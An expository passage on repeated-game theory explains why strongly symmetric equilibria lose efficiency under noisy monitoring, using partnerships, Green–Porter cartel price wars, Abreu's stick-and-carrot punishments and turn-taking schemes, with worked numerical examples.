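We can isolate the efficiency loss from symmetry in the earlier partnership where each player has a separate signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if that player works and 0.4 if that player shirks. These signals satisfy pairwise full rank, so patient partners can each approach a payoff of 2 if they may transfer value.

Partners who always act alike have to punish both or neither. They can choose which combinations of signals trigger the punishment:

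| Punish both partners when | Chance if both work | Chance if one shirks | Likelihood ratio | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one signal is bad | 0.19 | 0.46 | 2.42 | 1.30 |
| Exactly one signal is bad | 0.18 | 0.42 | 2.33 | 1.25 |
| Both signals are bad | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 1.67 |

They could also punish both partners whenever player 1's signal is bad. That would give player 1 a reason to work, but player 2's effort would not affect the punishment.

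The best test punishes only when both signals are bad. Honest partners fail it only once in a hundred periods, but its likelihood ratio and the payoff of 5/3 are the same as in the original partnership. Player 2's signal contains no information about player 1's effort, so for player 1 it only randomizes whether the partners act on player 1's own bad signal, much like the lottery in the forgiving trigger strategy. If player 2 is honest, the partners ignore player 1's bad signal nine times out of ten.

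No other symmetric scheme does better. A punishment that hits both partners must deter each of them, so its effectiveness depends on the average of two likelihood ratios, one for each partner's deviation. When both signals are bad, both ratios are 4. When only player 1's signal is bad, the ratio is 4 for a deviation by player 1 but 2/3 for one by player 2, an average of 2.33. Splitting bad outcomes into late projects and faulty ones, as in the earlier example, doesn't help symmetric partners either, because the ratios there are 4.2 and 3.8, which also average 4.

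Partners with separate signals thus lose 1/3 each solely because they act alike. They have enough information to reward one partner and punish the other, but they don't use it.

### The limit of symmetric payoffs

SSE payoffs lie on the line where both players get equal payoffs, so finding their limit requires the extended version of the linear program. Fudenberg and colleagues (2007) apply it by requiring all players to take the same action today and every continuation payoff to lie on that line.

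Strongly symmetric equilibrium payoffs lie on a line, so there are only two directions to consider. To find the highest payoff, the program allows continuation payoffs to fall but not rise, and to find the lowest, it does the reverse. Finding the lowest payoff can be important in a cartel, where firms may accept a very unprofitable price war if good behaviour during it earns them a quick return to high prices. In the partnership, the lowest payoff is easy to find because both partners shirk and get 0.

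Fudenberg and colleagues proved that the set of SSE payoffs converges to the interval between the two solutions as δ approaches 1. If that interval is a single point, the point is the payoff of the symmetric equilibrium of the one-period game.

For both versions of the partnership, the interval runs from 0 to 5/3. The gap between 5/3 and the highest equal payoff in the unrestricted program is the part of the loss due to symmetry. The SSE result assumes that signal probabilities stay the same when players swap actions. Separate signals don't satisfy this assumption, but the general theorem in the 2007 article covers them too.

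The same method applies to markets in which players behave alike only within groups, such as buyers and sellers. With two or more groups of long-lived players, the payoffs no longer lie on a single line, and computing the equilibrium set at a fixed δ can be impractical, but its limit is still fairly easy to compute.

### Collective punishment in large groups

Punishing everyone works especially badly in large groups. Suppose ten people each have a separate signal with the same probabilities as before. Each gets 2 if all work, gains 1 by shirking and gets 0 if all shirk. They punish everyone when the number of bad signals reaches a threshold:

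| Bad signals needed | Chance that an honest group fails | Likelihood ratio | Best payoff | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1.18 | No cooperation | – |
| 3 | 7% | 1.74 | 0.64 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 2.37 | 1.27 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 4 | 1.67 | 0.9999999995 |

With a low threshold, bad luck among the other nine usually decides whether the group fails, so one person's effort hardly matters. A high threshold gives better evidence but is reached so rarely that only extremely patient people would respond to it.

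*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for groups in which independent noise affects each member. Cooperation is impossible in equilibria whose continuation payoffs all lie on one line, a class that includes SSE, unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to the size of the group.

Punishing individuals is far less demanding. If each member's own result becomes public with a fixed probability, a folk theorem holds as long as 1/(1 − δ) grows faster than the logarithm of the group's size. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which monitors the sales of its more than 7,000 producers. Those who break the rules may face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Individual producers do not seem to comply out of fear of a price war.

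### Why economists still study symmetric equilibria

Economists study SSE in large part because they are convenient. Finding the best SSE means finding one number, whereas other equilibria require computing a whole set of payoffs. Kim and Obara call SSE a natural refinement for symmetric games and note that many applied economists study nothing else. But an analysis restricted to SSE can understate what a cartel or team could achieve, as the partnership with separate signals shows.

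Another argument is based on bargaining. In *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1989) assume that players who can talk will renegotiate as the game proceeds. They argue that all players in a symmetric game presumably have the same bargaining power. A player who faces a low continuation payoff can therefore object if some other self-enforcing agreement gives every player a higher continuation payoff than that after every history.

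Grim trigger with visible actions fails this test. A deviation leaves both partners with 0 from then on. At δ = 0.9, they could deter shirking just as well by shirking for only one period after a deviation and then returning to work. Under that plan, neither partner ever expects less than 1.8, so a partner facing 0 forever has a credible objection.

Although the definition does not require players to act alike, the published version, by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), shows that under modest assumptions the equilibria that survive all such objections are strongly symmetric. This gives a reason for symmetry beyond convenience. But the theorem covers games with visible actions, so it does not establish that partners would choose to act alike when signals are noisy, which is when symmetry lowers their payoffs.

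Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, any group of players can agree to deviate together for one period, taking later play as given. A perfect coalitional equilibrium is a plan from which no individual or group ever wants to deviate in this way. Actions are visible in the model, so noise plays no part.

In the partnership, no strongly symmetric plan passes their test at any δ. Suppose some did, and let w be the lowest payoff that any of them gives each partner. Whatever the plan prescribes today, the partners can agree to work instead, which gives each at least 2(1 − δ) + δw. To prevent this, w must be at least that large, which implies w ≥ 2. Every continuation payoff is then exactly 2, so a partner who shirks loses nothing later, and both would shirk. Grim trigger fails because both partners want to call off the punishment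 once it starts.

Ali and Liu show that this holds for all symmetric games of this type. A strongly symmetric plan survives only if the best symmetric outcome is immune to deviations by individuals and groups in the one-period game, and then the players don't need punishments.

The two theories differ in what players can do when they dislike a punishment. For Abreu and his coauthors, an objection counts only if there is a better agreement that could itself sustain cooperation, so some punishments survive. Ali and Liu let the partners skip today's punishment without proposing a new agreement for the future. That is a strong assumption in a partnership, since each partner would be tempted to shirk after agreeing to work. Hidden effort would make such a deal even harder to sustain, because neither could check whether the other had kept it. Ali and Liu also study a version in which group deviations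 must withstand further deviations by their own members. For patient players, both versions allow the same full set of payoffs when asymmetric plans are included.

Asymmetric punishments avoid the problem. Suppose that a partner who shirks alone must work alone for one period, after which both return to work. The other partner gets 3 during that period and does not want to end it early. If both deviate together, the plan punishes only player 1, as a scapegoat, so player 1 has no reason to join a deviation from cooperation. With the partnership's payoffs, this plan deters both individual and joint deviations whenever δ is at least 1/3, the same minimum as for ordinary grim trigger. Ali and Liu use such scapegoats to show that, unless some players' interests coincide completely, patient players can reach essentially the same payoffs whether or not groups can deviate together.

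## Cartels that see only the market price

A cartel keeps its price high by limiting output, but the high price gives every member a reason to produce more than agreed. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret price cutting is the greatest obstacle to collusion where new firms cannot enter. Green and Porter (1984) built a repeated game around this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. The firms see only the market price, which falls when someone overproduces but also when demand is weak.

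### The trigger price

Each firm chooses its output, and all sell the same product at the same price. That price is θ × P(Q), where Q is total output and θ is a random demand shock with an average of 1. Nobody observes the shock or another firm's output.

Suppose there are two firms, P(Q) is 16 − Q, and each unit costs 4 to produce. If both firms produce x, each expects a profit of x(12 − 2x). In the Cournot equilibrium, which is the equilibrium of the one-period game, each produces 4 units and earns 16. A monopolist would produce 6, so the firms maximize their joint profit by producing 3 each and earning 18 each. But a firm whose rival produces 3 could earn 20.25 today by producing 4.5.

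Green and Porter's firms begin with an agreed output below the Cournot level. When the price falls below a trigger, they all produce their Cournot outputs for T − 1 periods, whatever the price does in the meantime, and then go back to the agreed output. Let π be a firm's expected profit in a normal period, π_C its Cournot profit, and F the probability that the price falls below the trigger when everyone keeps to the agreement. Its average profit is

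v = π_C + (π − π_C)/(1 + LF), where L = δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−1).

L is the length of a price war, with later periods discounted. A war costs each firm L(v − π_C), in units of today's profit.

Suppose the shock θ lies between 0 and 16/15 and falls below any x in that range with probability (15x/16)¹⁵. Prices then have a standard deviation of about 6% of their average. At δ = 0.99, the firms can agree to produce 3.5 each, with a trigger price of 7.86 and wars of 36 periods. In normal periods the price averages 9 and falls below the trigger 5% of the time. L is about 30, so each firm's average profit is 16 + 1.5/2.5 = 16.6, and a war costs it 18.

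A firm that produces 3.6 instead of 3.5 earns 0.14 more today but raises the chance of a price war from 5% to 5.9%, which costs it 0.16. Producing 4.25, the best one-period reply, would earn it 0.56 more today but raise the chance of a price war to 18%, which would cost it 2.4.

### Price wars without cheating

In this equilibrium no firm exceeds its agreed output. Each firm can work out what the others will do, so it knows that a low price is due to weak demand. As Green and Porter explain, the firms start a price war anyway for the same reason that honest partners carry out grim trigger, which is that nobody would keep to the agreement without the threat.

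In Green and Porter's model, the sudden fall and later recovery of prices in a price war is part of a stable cartel. Economists had commonly taken this pattern as a sign that a cartel had broken down and re-formed, or that its members were fighting off an entrant. Some concluded that the authorities need not intervene in such markets because collusion was already failing.

Price wars also make collusion easier to detect. In earlier models without uncertainty, the threat of punishment always deterred cheating, so firms never carried it out, and price data alone might not reveal whether they were colluding. When wars occur, a statistician can estimate the trigger and the length of a war from the sequence of prices. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. Porter estimated that a war in that cartel had about a 2.5% chance of starting each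 week and lasted about ten weeks, which implies roughly one war a year. Green and Porter called this presumptive evidence, and acknowledged that the model's assumptions severely limit where it applies directly.

### The best output is above the monopoly level

The two firms could try to produce the monopoly output in normal periods, but the temptation to cheat would be greater and they would need more frequent or longer wars. An extra unit of output earns a firm 3 at the margin if both produce 3, and only 1.5 if both produce 3.5. With the shock in the example, the firms must accept an expected loss from wars of (12 − 3y)(16 − 2y)/15 per normal period when the agreed output is y:

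| Output of each firm | Average price | Profit in a normal period | Expected loss from wars | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (monopoly) | 10 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 3.25 | 9.5 | 17.88 | 1.43 | 16.45 |
| 3.5 | 9 | 17.5 | 0.9 | 16.6 |
| 3.75 | 8.5 | 16.88 | 0.43 | 16.45 |
| 4 (Cournot) | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Profit is highest at the monopoly output, so producing slightly more costs the firms almost nothing in normal periods. But even a small increase reduces the temptation to cheat, and with it the loss from price wars. The firms could not sustain the monopoly output at all with this kind of war, because the wars would use up the whole gain from colluding, and a return to Cournot profits would then be no threat.

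Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, proved that the best agreed output generally exceeds the monopoly level. He also found that the best total output never falls when demand becomes more variable or the number of firms grows, and that it reaches the Cournot level with very many firms. In the example, the two firms should produce 3.25 each if the standard deviation of the price is 3% of its average, and 3.75 each if it is 10%. At 14%, they can do no better than Cournot. With the original noise, the best total output for five firms is 8, compared with a Cournot total of 10, and fifty firms cannot collude at all.

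### Harsher punishments when outputs are visible

Green and Porter's price wars are mild, since firms still earn what they would without a cartel. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, asked how severe a credible punishment can be when firms see each other's outputs. The most severe credible symmetric punishment is called stick and carrot. All firms produce a very large amount for one period and then return to collusion for good. If any firm deviates in either phase, the punishment restarts.

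In the two-firm example, suppose each firm produces 5 units in the stick period and 3 in every carrot period. The price in the stick period is 6 and each firm earns 10, then 18 in every later period. At δ ≈ 0.28, its discounted average profit is 12.25, well below the Cournot profit of 16. A firm could earn 12.25 in the stick period by cutting its output to 3.5, but the punishment would then start again, so its average would still be 12.25 and it would gain nothing. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise explain that firms carry out a costly punishment because refusing would prolong it and delay the reward.

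A harsher threat lets less patient firms collude. They can sustain the monopoly output with stick and carrot if δ is at least 0.28, but they need a δ of at least 0.53 if they threaten Cournot output forever. At δ = 0.2 neither threat sustains the monopoly output, but the firms can still hold output to 3.29 each with the best stick and carrot, or to 3.64 with the Cournot threat.

The carrot is the reward that makes firms willing to go through the stick, and it is also the most collusive symmetric output that the punishment can sustain. Abreu could therefore find both outputs by solving two equations. In the example, the stick and the carrot are equally far from the Cournot output of 4, as long as the firms are no more patient than they must be to sustain the monopoly profit.

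Sufficiently patient firms can drive the value of the punishment down to 0. No punishment can be harsher, because a firm can always secure 0 by producing nothing. At δ = 8/11, about 0.73, the two firms in the example reach this value by producing 12 units each for one period. The price falls to 0 and each firm loses 48, which exactly cancels the value of earning 18 in every later period. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) points out that if the harshest symmetric punishment still leaves the firms with positive profits, some asymmetric punishment is more severe. Abreu could describe asymmetric punishments less fully because they change over time in complicated ways.

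### The best symmetric cartel with a noisy price

When firms see only the price, bad luck sometimes triggers a punishment, so it is less obvious whether harsher punishments help. Abreu and colleagues settled the question in a 1986 article. They dropped Green and Porter's assumption that firms punish by returning to Cournot output for a fixed time, and looked for the best equilibrium among all those in which firms behave alike and do not randomize.

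That equilibrium has two regimes, each with its own output and its own range of prices that keep the firms in it. The firms produce the collusive output until the price leaves the first range, then produce the punishment output until the price leaves the second. They need to remember only which regime they are in, because by the bang-bang property they are always in the first period of either the best or the worst symmetric equilibrium.

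These punishments differ from Green and Porter's price wars in two ways. Their length is random, because when they end depends on the price. They can also be worse than Cournot, like Abreu's stick. If each firm is supposed to produce more than its best one-period reply, it is tempted to cut back, which would tend to raise the price. To remove that temptation, a low price must make a return to collusion more likely. The same low price can therefore start a punishment during collusion and end one that is already under way.

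Harsher punishments help because the firms can use them less often. In a survey passage quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), Pearce explains that a milder punishment has to apply to a larger set of prices, which generally makes good and bad behaviour harder to tell apart. The same reasoning explains why Porter often found it best to make price wars at the Cournot output permanent, which lets the firms use a lower trigger price.

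Suppose the demand shock in the example has a lognormal distribution with the same standard deviation as before. Very low prices are then much stronger evidence of overproduction than moderately low ones. At δ of about 0.88, firms that produce 3.5 each and threaten to switch to Cournot output forever need a trigger that honest firms set off 5% of the time, and they earn 17.09 on average. If the worst equilibrium gave each firm 12 instead of 16, they could use a trigger that honest firms set off only 0.8% of the time, and they would earn 17.19 on average.

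With the original shock, severity would not raise the profits of patient firms. Every price that a cheating firm could bring about is equally strong evidence against it, so a war in 10% of normal periods and a much longer one in 1.5% of them are equally good:

| Trigger price | Chance of a war per normal period | Length of a war at δ = 0.99 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.23 | 10% | 16 periods | 16.6 |
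| 7.86 | 5% | 36 periods | 16.6 |
| 7.26 | 1.5% | Permanent | 16.6 |

Harsher punishments would only let less patient firms reach 16.6. No symmetric equilibrium without randomization gives firms more, so even extremely patient firms fall 1.4 short of the monopoly profit of 18. With the lognormal shock, this gap disappears as δ approaches 1, as it does in the partnership with normally distributed revenue.

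### Why equal outputs hide the deviator

The price depends on total output alone. Suppose each firm can produce either 3 or 4 units. If both are supposed to produce 3, the total rises from 6 to 7 whichever of them cheats, and the distribution of prices is exactly the same in the two cases. It is different if firm 1 is supposed to produce 3 and firm 2 to produce 4:

| Agreed outputs | Total if nobody deviates | Total if firm 1 deviates | Total if firm 2 deviates |
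|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Now a deviation by firm 1 tends to lower the price, and a deviation by firm 2 tends to raise it. If the price can take enough different values, pairwise full rank holds.

Fudenberg and colleagues, in their 1990 article on short-lived players, attributed the cartels' limiting inefficiency to restricting attention to symmetric equilibria. They based this on their folk theorem, so it holds provided the public information permits what they call the "statistical identification" of a deviator.

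Unequal outputs do not guarantee that the firms can tell deviations apart. If each firm can produce 2, 3, 4 or 5 units and the agreed outputs are 3 and 4, an extra unit from either firm raises the total to 8. The firms can tell all deviations apart if the agreed outputs are 2 for firm 1 and 5 for firm 2, because firm 1 can then only raise the total and firm 2 can only lower it. Such outputs may be far from what the cartel wants, but under the 1994 theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues, very patient firms can stay close to the outputs they prefer by randomizing slightly, as in the partnership with good, fair and bad outcomes. If the only choices are 3 and 4 units, one firm might produce 3 for certain while the other occasionally produces 4.

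The firms also need to see more than whether the price was high or low. With only two possible signals, they would face the same problem as Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partners, and treating the firms differently would not restore full efficiency. A trigger price reduces the public record to these two outcomes, even though the price itself contains more information.

Green and Porter gave a separate reason for punishing everyone. The firms in their model choose only output and sell at a common price, so the others "would have no way of isolating" a suspected cheat. That is true of a price war, which hurts all sellers. Over a longer period, though, the cartel could shift some of a suspect's share of the output to the others, or let firms take turns.

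### Markets that reveal more than one number

Cheating firms are easier to identify when each firm has its own price. *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1991) changes the Green–Porter model so that firms sell different products and can pay each other. The products' separate prices, unlike a single market price, indicate which firms are most likely to have cheated. Under a technical assumption, payments between the firms can then induce the efficient outcome without collective punishments.

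Symmetry can be even more limiting when firms hide their prices but publish their sales, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* (2007) proves that, in a class of such markets, symmetric punishments cannot sustain any collusion. This can happen when two firms share a fixed number of customers. If firm 1 cuts its price slightly, it tends to sell more than firm 2, and if it raises its price slightly, it tends to sell less. A symmetric punishment depends on the size of the gap between their sales, not on which firm sold more, so a small cut and an equally small rise are equally likely to trigger it. A very small cut therefore hardly changes the risk of punishment, but it does bring in extra profit, so no symmetric punishment deters it. In the asymmetric scheme that does sustain collusion, firms that sell more than their quotas compensate those that sell less.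 The cartels could have made these transfers by buying from one another.

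## Recovering efficiency by giving players unequal roles

When two firms produce the same amount, a fall in the market price is equally strong evidence that either one deviated. If they also share every punishment, they could not act on evidence about which one did. Unequal roles can remove both obstacles. They can make one firm's deviation look different from the other's, and in some games they mean that only one player at a time needs an incentive.

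### A cartel that takes turns

Suppose two firms have the same constant unit cost and each can produce 0, 1 or 2 units. Each spreads its output evenly over four regional markets. In each market the price is either equal to unit cost or 10 above it, and the high price becomes less likely as total output rises. As in Green and Porter's model, the firms see prices but not each other's output.

| Total output | Chance of the high price in each market | Expected joint profit |
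|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8 |

A monopolist would produce 2 units and earn 12. If each firm produces 1, each earns 6, but either could earn 7 by producing 2. Producing 2 is the best reply to anything the rival does, so in a single period both produce 2 and earn 4 each.

If the firms agree on 1 unit each, either of them can change the total to 1 or to 3. Their deviations look alike, and the stacked matrix has rank 3, whereas pairwise full rank would require 5. The firms must therefore destroy value. Their best option is to punish only when all four prices are low, which is seven times as likely when one firm produces 2 as when both produce 1. By the likelihood-ratio formula, this costs each firm 1/(7 − 1), or 0.17, so each earns at most 5.83, however patient they are.

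If firm 1 produces 2 units and firm 2 produces none, firm 1 can only lower the total, to 1 or 0, and firm 2 can only raise it, to 3 or 4. The stacked matrix then has five different rows, one for each total. The number of high prices can also take five values, from 0 to 4. Because the chance of a high price differs at every total, the five rows are linearly independent, and pairwise full rank holds.

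The active firm earns 12 and cannot earn more today. The idle firm could earn 3.5 by producing 1 unit or 4 by producing 2. To keep it out, the active firm can transfer 31.25 of future profit to it, in units of today's payoff, whenever all four prices are high. This happens 13% of the time if the idle firm stays out, 1.5% if it produces 1 unit and 0.2% if it produces 2. By producing, the idle firm would forgo expected rewards of 3.6 or 4, which is at least what it would gain. The active firm has no reason to cut its output, because it would then have to pay more often. The firms' joint profit remains 12.

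The reward is more turns as the active firm. If the firms switch roles often enough, each earns about 6 on average. Because pairwise full rank holds, the mixed-action theorem that *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* summarizes implies that patient firms can approach this split in equilibrium.

The scheme relies on firm 1 being unable to produce more than 2 units. If it could produce 3, doing so would reduce its profit by only 1.5 and affect prices in the same way as the idle firm producing 1 unit. Any transfer that makes the idle firm pay firm 1 3.5 for producing that unit would also make it pay 3.5 when firm 1 produces 3. Firm 1 would therefore overproduce at the idle firm's expense.

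Constant unit costs also matter, because if a firm's second unit cost more than its first, having one firm produce both units would waste money. The firms would then want to produce close to 1 unit each, randomizing slightly. The 1994 folk theorem covers both complications, provided prices can take enough different values.

### When one worker is better than two

In the two-signal partnership, the signal is too poor to tell the partners apart whatever they do. Unequal roles can still help if efficiency does not require both to work. Keep the signal probabilities and raise a lone shirker's payoff from 3 to 6:

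| | Player 2 works | Player 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 works** | 2, 2 | −1, 6 |
| **Player 1 shirks** | 6, −1 | 0, 0 |

One worker now produces a total of 5, more than the 4 that two produce. Partners who always act alike cannot use this. If both work, shirking now gains 4 instead of 1, so the expected loss from punishments rises to 4/3 each, and each partner's best payoff is 2/3.

Suppose instead that player 1 works and player 2 shirks. As in the original partnership, player 1 needs a gap of 10/3 between the two outcomes, and player 2 can provide it through transfers. Working would lower player 2's payoff by 4 and make player 2 more likely to have to reward player 1.

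The transfer works even though two outcomes are too few for pairwise identifiability. A deviation by the worker can only make good outcomes rarer, and a deviation by the shirker can only make them more common, so a transfer from the shirker to the worker after good outcomes discourages both deviations.

The partners can take turns according to a running account of what each can expect. Let v be the worker's average payoff from today on. Promise-keeping and the gap of 10/3 determine the worker's continuation payoff:

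- after a good outcome, [v + (7/3)(1 − δ)]/δ;
- after a bad outcome, [v − (1 − δ)]/δ.

The other partner's continuation payoff is 5 minus this amount. In each period the partner with the lower payoff works. At δ = 0.9, the first few periods might look like this:

| Period | Player 1's average payoff from now on | Player 2's average payoff from now on | Who works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Player 1, by agreement | Good |
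| 2 | 3.04 | 1.96 | Player 2 | Good |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.44 | Player 2 | Bad |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.60 | Player 1 | Bad |
| 5 | 2.56 | 2.44 | Player 2 | … |

A worker's account usually improves, because the worker has just given up 1 to benefit the other partner. It improves more after a good outcome. If period 3 had ended in a good outcome, player 2 would have started period 4 with 2.97 instead of 2.60. Exactly one partner works in every period, so the total is always 5.

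The account must always stay at a level the partners can deliver. When δ is at least 29/38 (about 0.763), payoffs that both start between 1 and 4 stay in that range, and the partners can get exactly 2.5 each.

The partners cannot divide the total payoff of 5 in every possible way. A worker loses 1 today and expects a reward of 0.6 × 10/3 = 2, for a total of 1 if a bad outcome carries no penalty. A partner who expects less than 1 must therefore lose something after a bad outcome. The shortfall below 1 then grows by a factor of 1/δ with each further bad outcome, until the partner expects less than 0 and would rather shirk forever. Exact efficiency therefore requires that each partner expect at least 1. Very patient partners can get close to some more unequal divisions, such as 0.5 and 4.5, by destroying value in the rare cases when a partner's expected payoff falls too low, but they cannot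 get close to 0 and 5.

### Reaching efficiency exactly

In the original partnership, the partners cannot average exactly 2 each, because any reward or punishment would lower their total. The modified partnership has a line of efficient payoffs, and the partners can move along it without loss.

Fudenberg and colleagues turned this observation into a general condition in their 2007 article. They solve the linear program on a line of efficient payoffs, or a plane with more players, using only actions whose payoffs lie on it and restricting continuation payoffs to it. If the solution is not empty, sufficiently patient players can reach every point in its interior exactly. For the modified partnership, each player's payoff in the solution ranges from 1 to 4.

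For the cartel, it runs from 4.05, the idle firm's expected reward, to 7.95. The firms can therefore also split the monopoly profit exactly, and a δ of 0.945 is enough.

Equilibria of this type are robust to renegotiation because the continuation payoffs are efficient after every history, so the players can never find another plan that all of them prefer. Firms in a price war would all gain by calling it off, but a firm whose rival has earned an extra turn has nothing to offer the rival for giving it up.

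In *Efficient outcomes in repeated games with limited monitoring*, van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2015) calculated how patient the players must be, rather than showing only that some δ below 1 is enough. They gave explicit thresholds for games with any number of players and only two signals, good and bad. They assumed that each player has one favourite combination of actions, and that every other combination yields a lower weighted total payoff than taking turns among the favourites. In the modified partnership, a player's favourite is to shirk while the partner works. They also assumed that when one player's favourite is being played, any profitable deviation by another player makes the bad signal more likely.

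Two further conditions keep the transfers from giving players new reasons to deviate. The player whose turn it is gains future payoff after a bad signal, so that player must not be able to cause one with little loss of current payoff. This condition fails if the active firm has spare capacity. The other players gain future payoff after a good signal, so they must not be able to make one more likely with too little loss of current payoff, for example by working harder than planned.

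Van der Schaar and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, if there are two players and both signals are always possible, then either no efficient payoffs are possible at any δ, or the set of efficient equilibrium payoffs is the same for every δ from some threshold up, so patience beyond that threshold doesn't help. For the modified partnership, their formulas give the minimum of 1 and the threshold of 0.763.

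In one of their examples, two partners get in each other's way, so a good outcome is most likely if exactly one of them works. Suppose its probability is 0.8 if one works, 0.5 if both work and 0.2 if neither does. A lone worker gets 0, a lone shirker gets 3, and two shirkers get 1 each. By taking turns working, the partners can share a total of 3 in every period if δ is at least 11/12, but each must get at least 4/3 on average. If a lone shirker got 8/3 or less, these two minimum payoffs would use up the entire total, so the partners could not take turns and efficiency would be impossible at any δ.

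Van der Schaar and colleagues also apply the result to contests and to users who share a computer server. The users send data through the server, and an agency tells them only whether the delay exceeded some limit. Efficiency requires that only one user send data at a time. The best choice of limit depends on the agency's aim. In one of their simulations, a low limit allowed the widest range of efficient divisions, while a high limit made some efficient division possible for the least patient users.

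### Getting close when exact efficiency is impossible

Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, first considered the case in which both partners should work and only success or failure is visible. The partners agree in advance how to divide the proceeds. The original two-signal partnership is a special case, and no division raises the joint payoff above the bound of 10/3.

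The researchers later studied teams in which it is inefficient for everyone to work. According to KAKEN's *Repeated game analysis on long-term partnerships*, the final report on a Japanese research grant, they found a necessary and sufficient condition for exact efficiency, and obtained approximate efficiency where that condition fails.

A noisier version of the modified partnership shows that one can hold without the other. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is still 0.9 with two workers and 0.6 with one, but 0.5 with none. A lone worker's effort now raises that chance by only 0.1, so the gap must be 1/0.1 = 10 instead of 10/3. Exact efficiency then requires a payoff of at least −1 + 0.6 × 10 = 5 for each partner, which is impossible because they have only 5 between them.

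Very patient partners can still get close to 2.5 each. When δ is near 1, the transfers after any one outcome are small. The partner with the lower account works, which tends to bring the accounts back together. Only a long run of bad luck drives an account so low that the partners have to destroy value, and as δ approaches 1, such runs become so rare that the expected loss goes to zero.

### Firms that owe each other market share

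Unequal roles may also depend on circumstances. In *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell 1999, published in 2001), prices are visible, but each firm's cost changes from period to period and only that firm knows it. An efficient cartel lets the firm with the lower cost serve the market, so a firm with a high cost has to reveal it and let the other firm sell.

Suppose customers buy one unit in total at a price of 10, and each firm's cost is 2 or 6 with equal probability. If the firms always split the market equally, each earns 3 on average. If the lower-cost firm serves everyone and they split the market only when their costs are equal, each earns 3.5. But a firm with a cost of 6 expects to earn 1 today if it reports its cost honestly and 3 if it claims a cost of 2.

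The firms can remove this temptation with favours. Whenever one firm stands aside, the other owes it 2 in future profit. An honest report then raises a firm's expected profit from favours by 2 compared with a false claim, because the firm might receive a favour instead of owing one. A firm with a low cost has no reason to pretend its cost is high, because it would lose 4 today by doing so.

The firms can settle the debt when their costs are equal, because joint profit then doesn't depend on which firm sells more. For example, when both have a cost of 2, an extra quarter of the market is worth 2. Athey and Bagwell proved that if there are finitely many cost levels, the firms can earn exactly the highest possible joint profit for every δ above some threshold below 1.

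Their equilibrium assigns one price to each cost report, so the other firms can tell at once if a firm's price doesn't match its report. The threat of returning to one-period competition deters such mismatches, and the firms never have to carry it out. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore extended their condition for exact efficiency. Players need transfers along the efficient line only to deter deviations that they can't detect with certainty. The threat of inefficient play can deter the rest, provided the efficient payoffs are better for everyone than some other payoffs that patient players can reach.

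Firms in a cartel that insists on symmetry cannot trade favours. In *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002) studied a similar market in which all firms bear any punishment equally. They found that in a wide range of settings, the best symmetric scheme for patient firms has no price wars and keeps the price fixed whatever the firms' costs are. Because the scheme does not use information about costs, the firms lose no profit on incentives to reveal their costs honestly. In the numerical example, each firm would get 3 under this scheme instead of 3.5.

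Favours lose value when costs change slowly, because a firm whose cost stays high can be repaid with market share only by serving customers its rival could serve more cheaply. *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (2008) shows that with two cost levels, firms can reach the highest joint profit only if they are patient relative to how long the shocks last. If costs never change and their distribution meets a technical condition, patient firms do best by charging the same price and sharing the market equally.

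### Agreeing on who goes first

Turn-taking requires the players to agree on whose turn it is. If both firms in the first cartel believe they are the active one, they produce 4 units and earn 4 each. In the modified partnership, two partners who each expect the other to work produce nothing of value. A public coin toss would decide who goes first, but two identical firms that cannot communicate may have no obvious way to choose. The players must also keep agreeing on whose turn it is from then on. Van der Schaar and colleagues give a rule that each player can apply separately, using only the public record.

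If the two firms alternate as monopolist, the one that goes first earns more, averaging 12/(1 + δ) against the second firm's 12δ/(1 + δ). These averages are 6.32 and 5.68 at δ = 0.9, and 8 and 4 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the second firm does no better by waiting its turn than by competing from the start, even if the firms could see each other's output. A more elaborate plan can compensate the second firm later, as the partners' account compensates the partner who works first, but only if that firm cares enough about later periods.

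Longer turns require more patience. Suppose switching production between firms is expensive, so each turn lasts ten periods. At δ = 0.9, the firm that waits would earn an average of 3.1, less than the 4 it gets by competing. At δ = 0.99, it would earn 5.7.

Players who are too impatient to take turns may still benefit from dividing roles permanently if they can write a contract. In the original two-signal partnership, equal partners cannot cooperate at all if δ is below 2/3. Kobayashi and colleagues show that one partner should then do all the work and keep all the proceeds. A good outcome is worth 20 more to the partnership than a bad one, so this partner gains 0.3 × 20 = 6 from effort that costs 4. The partner therefore works even in a single period, and the joint payoff is 2 instead of 0.

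## How the timing of information changes the loss

The discount factor δ can be close to 1 because the players care a lot about the distant future or because the periods are short. If r is the interest rate per unit of time and Δ is the length of a period, then δ = e^(−rΔ), so an interest rate of 0.01 with periods of length 1 gives the same δ as an interest rate of 1 with periods of length 0.01.

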